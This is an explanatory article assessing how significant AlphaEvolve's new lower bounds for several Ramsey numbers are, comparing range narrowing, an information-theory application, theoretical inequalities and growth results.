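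The paper drew little discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One submission had nine points and no comments after six days, according to a snapshot titled *Researchers improve lower bounds for some Ramsey numbers using AlphaEvolve* (2026).

In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) responded to Cremer's paper with a more useful comment on Mathstodon, a social network for people interested in mathematics. The writer called the search for Ramsey bounds "a pretty reasonable use of AI" because theory "really doesn't help us at all" and computation is almost the only option. The writer also called the progress "not that big" and praised Cremer for explaining the method as well as releasing the graphs. The writer disclaims expertise in the subject, but the post includes both sides of the argument over AlphaEvolve's gains.

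### How much a gain of one narrows the range

The argument against giving these results much importance is that raising a lower bound by one neither determines the exact value of any Ramsey number nor explains anything. Counting the possible values each new bound excluded is one way to test the first claim.

Radziszowski's tables give no upper bounds for R(4,16), R(4,18), R(4,19) or R(4,20). Applying the inequality R(r,s) ≤ R(r−1,s) + R(r,s−1) to his best upper bounds for smaller Ramsey numbers gives upper bounds of 461, 689, 821 and 966, respectively.

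| Ramsey number | Possible values before | Possible values after | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 9 | 8 | 11% |
| R(3,18) | 22 | 21 | 4.5% |
| R(4,13) | 119 | 118 | 0.8% |
| R(4,14) | 161 | 160 | 0.6% |
| R(4,15) | 207 | 206 | 0.5% |
| R(4,16) | 292 | 288 | 1.4% |
| R(4,18) | 485 | 481 | 0.8% |
| R(4,19) | 609 | 603 | 1.0% |
| R(4,20) | 733 | 730 | 0.4% |

By this measure, R(3,13) is the most significant of the nine results, and the larger April gains are no more impressive than the March ones. The sceptics have a strong point about the R(4,s) numbers, since even Yu's further gain of 15 for R(4,20) excluded only about 2% of the remaining values.

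However, much of each range may exist only because the upper bound is weak. Radziszowski credits the lower bound of 25 for R(4,5) to Kalbfleisch's work in the 1960s. That bound was already exact, but a matching upper bound was not proved until 1995. Nobody knows whether the true value of R(4,13) is also near the bottom of its range, but if it is, one more vertex covers more than 0.8% of the remaining distance to it.

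### What one more vertex provides

Coniglio and colleagues mention an application in information theory that gives the extra vertex a concrete meaning. Suppose a sender has two noisy channels, each with 60 symbols that correspond to the vertices of AlphaEvolve's witness for R(3,13). The receiver may confuse two symbols on channel A if an edge joins their vertices, and on channel B if no edge does.

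On channel A, a set of symbols that the receiver can always tell apart is an independent set, so it has at most 12 members. On channel B, such a set is a clique, so it has at most two. Choosing a set for each channel separately therefore gives at most 12 × 2 = 24 messages. But if the sender transmits the same symbol on both channels, the receiver can tell all 60 symbols apart, because it can confuse any two of them on only one channel.

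The previous record graph gave 59 messages by the same method. Because R(3,13) is at most 68, no pair of channels with safe sets limited to 12 and 2 symbols can give more than 67. The new graph gives 60, an increase of one when at most eight was possible.

### Had the records resisted specialists?

The argument for taking the gains seriously is that specialists had tried and failed to beat these records, and that theory is of little use for numbers of this size. This argument is stronger for some Ramsey numbers than for others.

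R(3,13) fits that description best, since its lower bound had risen by only two since 1966. R(4,13) and R(4,14) fit it less well, because Exoo and Tatarevic expected more computing time to produce better bounds. R(4,18) and R(4,19) fit it least, because their old records were set without a dedicated search.

Nagda and colleagues say they chose classic, well-studied problems to get results that "stand the test of time". A valid lower bound is always true, but a higher one can replace it as the record, as happened to their bound for R(4,20) after about four months.

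### How much theory helps

The claim that theory offers little help is easier to test. In *A constructive two-parameter Ramsey increment*, published in August 2026, Milos Tatarevic proves that

R(k+1,s+1) ≥ R(k,s) + 2k + 2s

whenever k is at least 5 and no larger than s. For the two numbers in Cremer's paper, this is far from enough. The known bound of 80 for R(5,7) gives R(6,8) ≥ 104, while Cremer's graph proves 135. For R(8,10), the inequality gives 284 from the known bound of 252 for R(7,9), compared with Cremer's 345. Here theHigherGeometer is nearly right that only computation helps.

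Tatarevic's inequality doesn't apply to any of AlphaEvolve's nine numbers, because it requires both group sizes to be at least 6. An older inequality does apply. It gives R(4,13) ≥ 133, six below AlphaEvolve's bound, and R(4,18) ≥ 205, only four below. Theory also supplied seed graphs for the searches, such as the cubic residue graph, so it seems to provide good starting points but rarely record bounds.

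### Can a witness graph explain anything?

A witness graph proves one inequality about one Ramsey number, but it doesn't show why the graph exists or whether there are similar graphs for other pairs. Tatarevic's inequality, by contrast, covers infinitely many pairs, and he has checked the proof in Lean.

Yet that inequality grew out of an improvement of one in the lower bound for R(12,12). An earlier inequality, applied twice to R(11,11) ≥ 1597, gives lower bounds of 1617 for R(11,12) and 1639 for R(12,12). In 2017, Tatarevic raised the bound for R(12,12) to 1640 by constructing a graph on 1,639 vertices. The construction suggested a general rule with an increment of 2k + 2s − 1. His 2026 paper proves a version with an increment one larger, which raises the bound for R(12,12) to 1641.

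A record graph can lead to a theorem if its construction has a pattern that someone can generalise. Tatarevic built his graph in planned steps and knew what each was for. Such a pattern may be harder to find in a graph that an evolved program found by random changes and repair. AlphaEvolve's circulant graphs are better candidates because a short distance set describes each one completely. Nobody appears to have published a general theorem based on any of the nine graphs yet.

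### Why single values say nothing about growth

Many mathematicians who work on Ramsey numbers study how the numbers grow, for example how fast R(3,k) increases as k becomes very large. In *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*, Macdonald (2026) contrasts this with "chasing one elusive number at a time".

Jeong Han Kim showed in 1995 that R(3,k) equals k²/log k times a factor that stays between two constants. According to Radziszowski, later work puts this factor between 1/2 and 1 for large k, and it is conjectured to approach 1/2. At k = 13, k²/log k is about 65.9, using the natural logarithm, so AlphaEvolve's improvement of the lower bound on R(3,13) from 60 to 61 raised the smallest possible factor there from 0.91 to 0.93.

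This is no evidence against 1/2, because the conjecture is about the value the factor approaches as k increases without limit. Changing every Ramsey number up to R(3,1000) would not affect that limit. The same reasoning applies to the growth of R(k,k), which mathematicians have proved lies between about 2^(k/2) and 3.8^k. None of AlphaEvolve's new bounds is for a number of that form.

Growth theorems are no more useful for finding single values. In 2023, Sam Mattheus and Jacques Verstraëte proved that R(4,k) is at least some constant times k³/(log k)⁴. Without a value for the constant, the theorem gives no lower bound for R(4,13).

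Research on how fast Ramsey numbers grow also advanced in 2026 and was received much more warmly. In *Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers* (2026), Domagoj Bradač brought the lower bound on R(s,k), for any fixed s and large k, to within a power of log k of the upper bound. An OpenAI model sharpened the result a few weeks later. For R(5,k), Computational Complexity's summary implies that the power of k in the lower bound rose from about 3 to 4. Joel Spencer, a mathematician who often worked with Erdős, told Macdonald that the result was "a tremendous breakthrough". But Bradač's proof relies on random choices and shows only that suitable graphs exist. He told Macdonald that ideally he would just present such a graph, but that nobody knows how.
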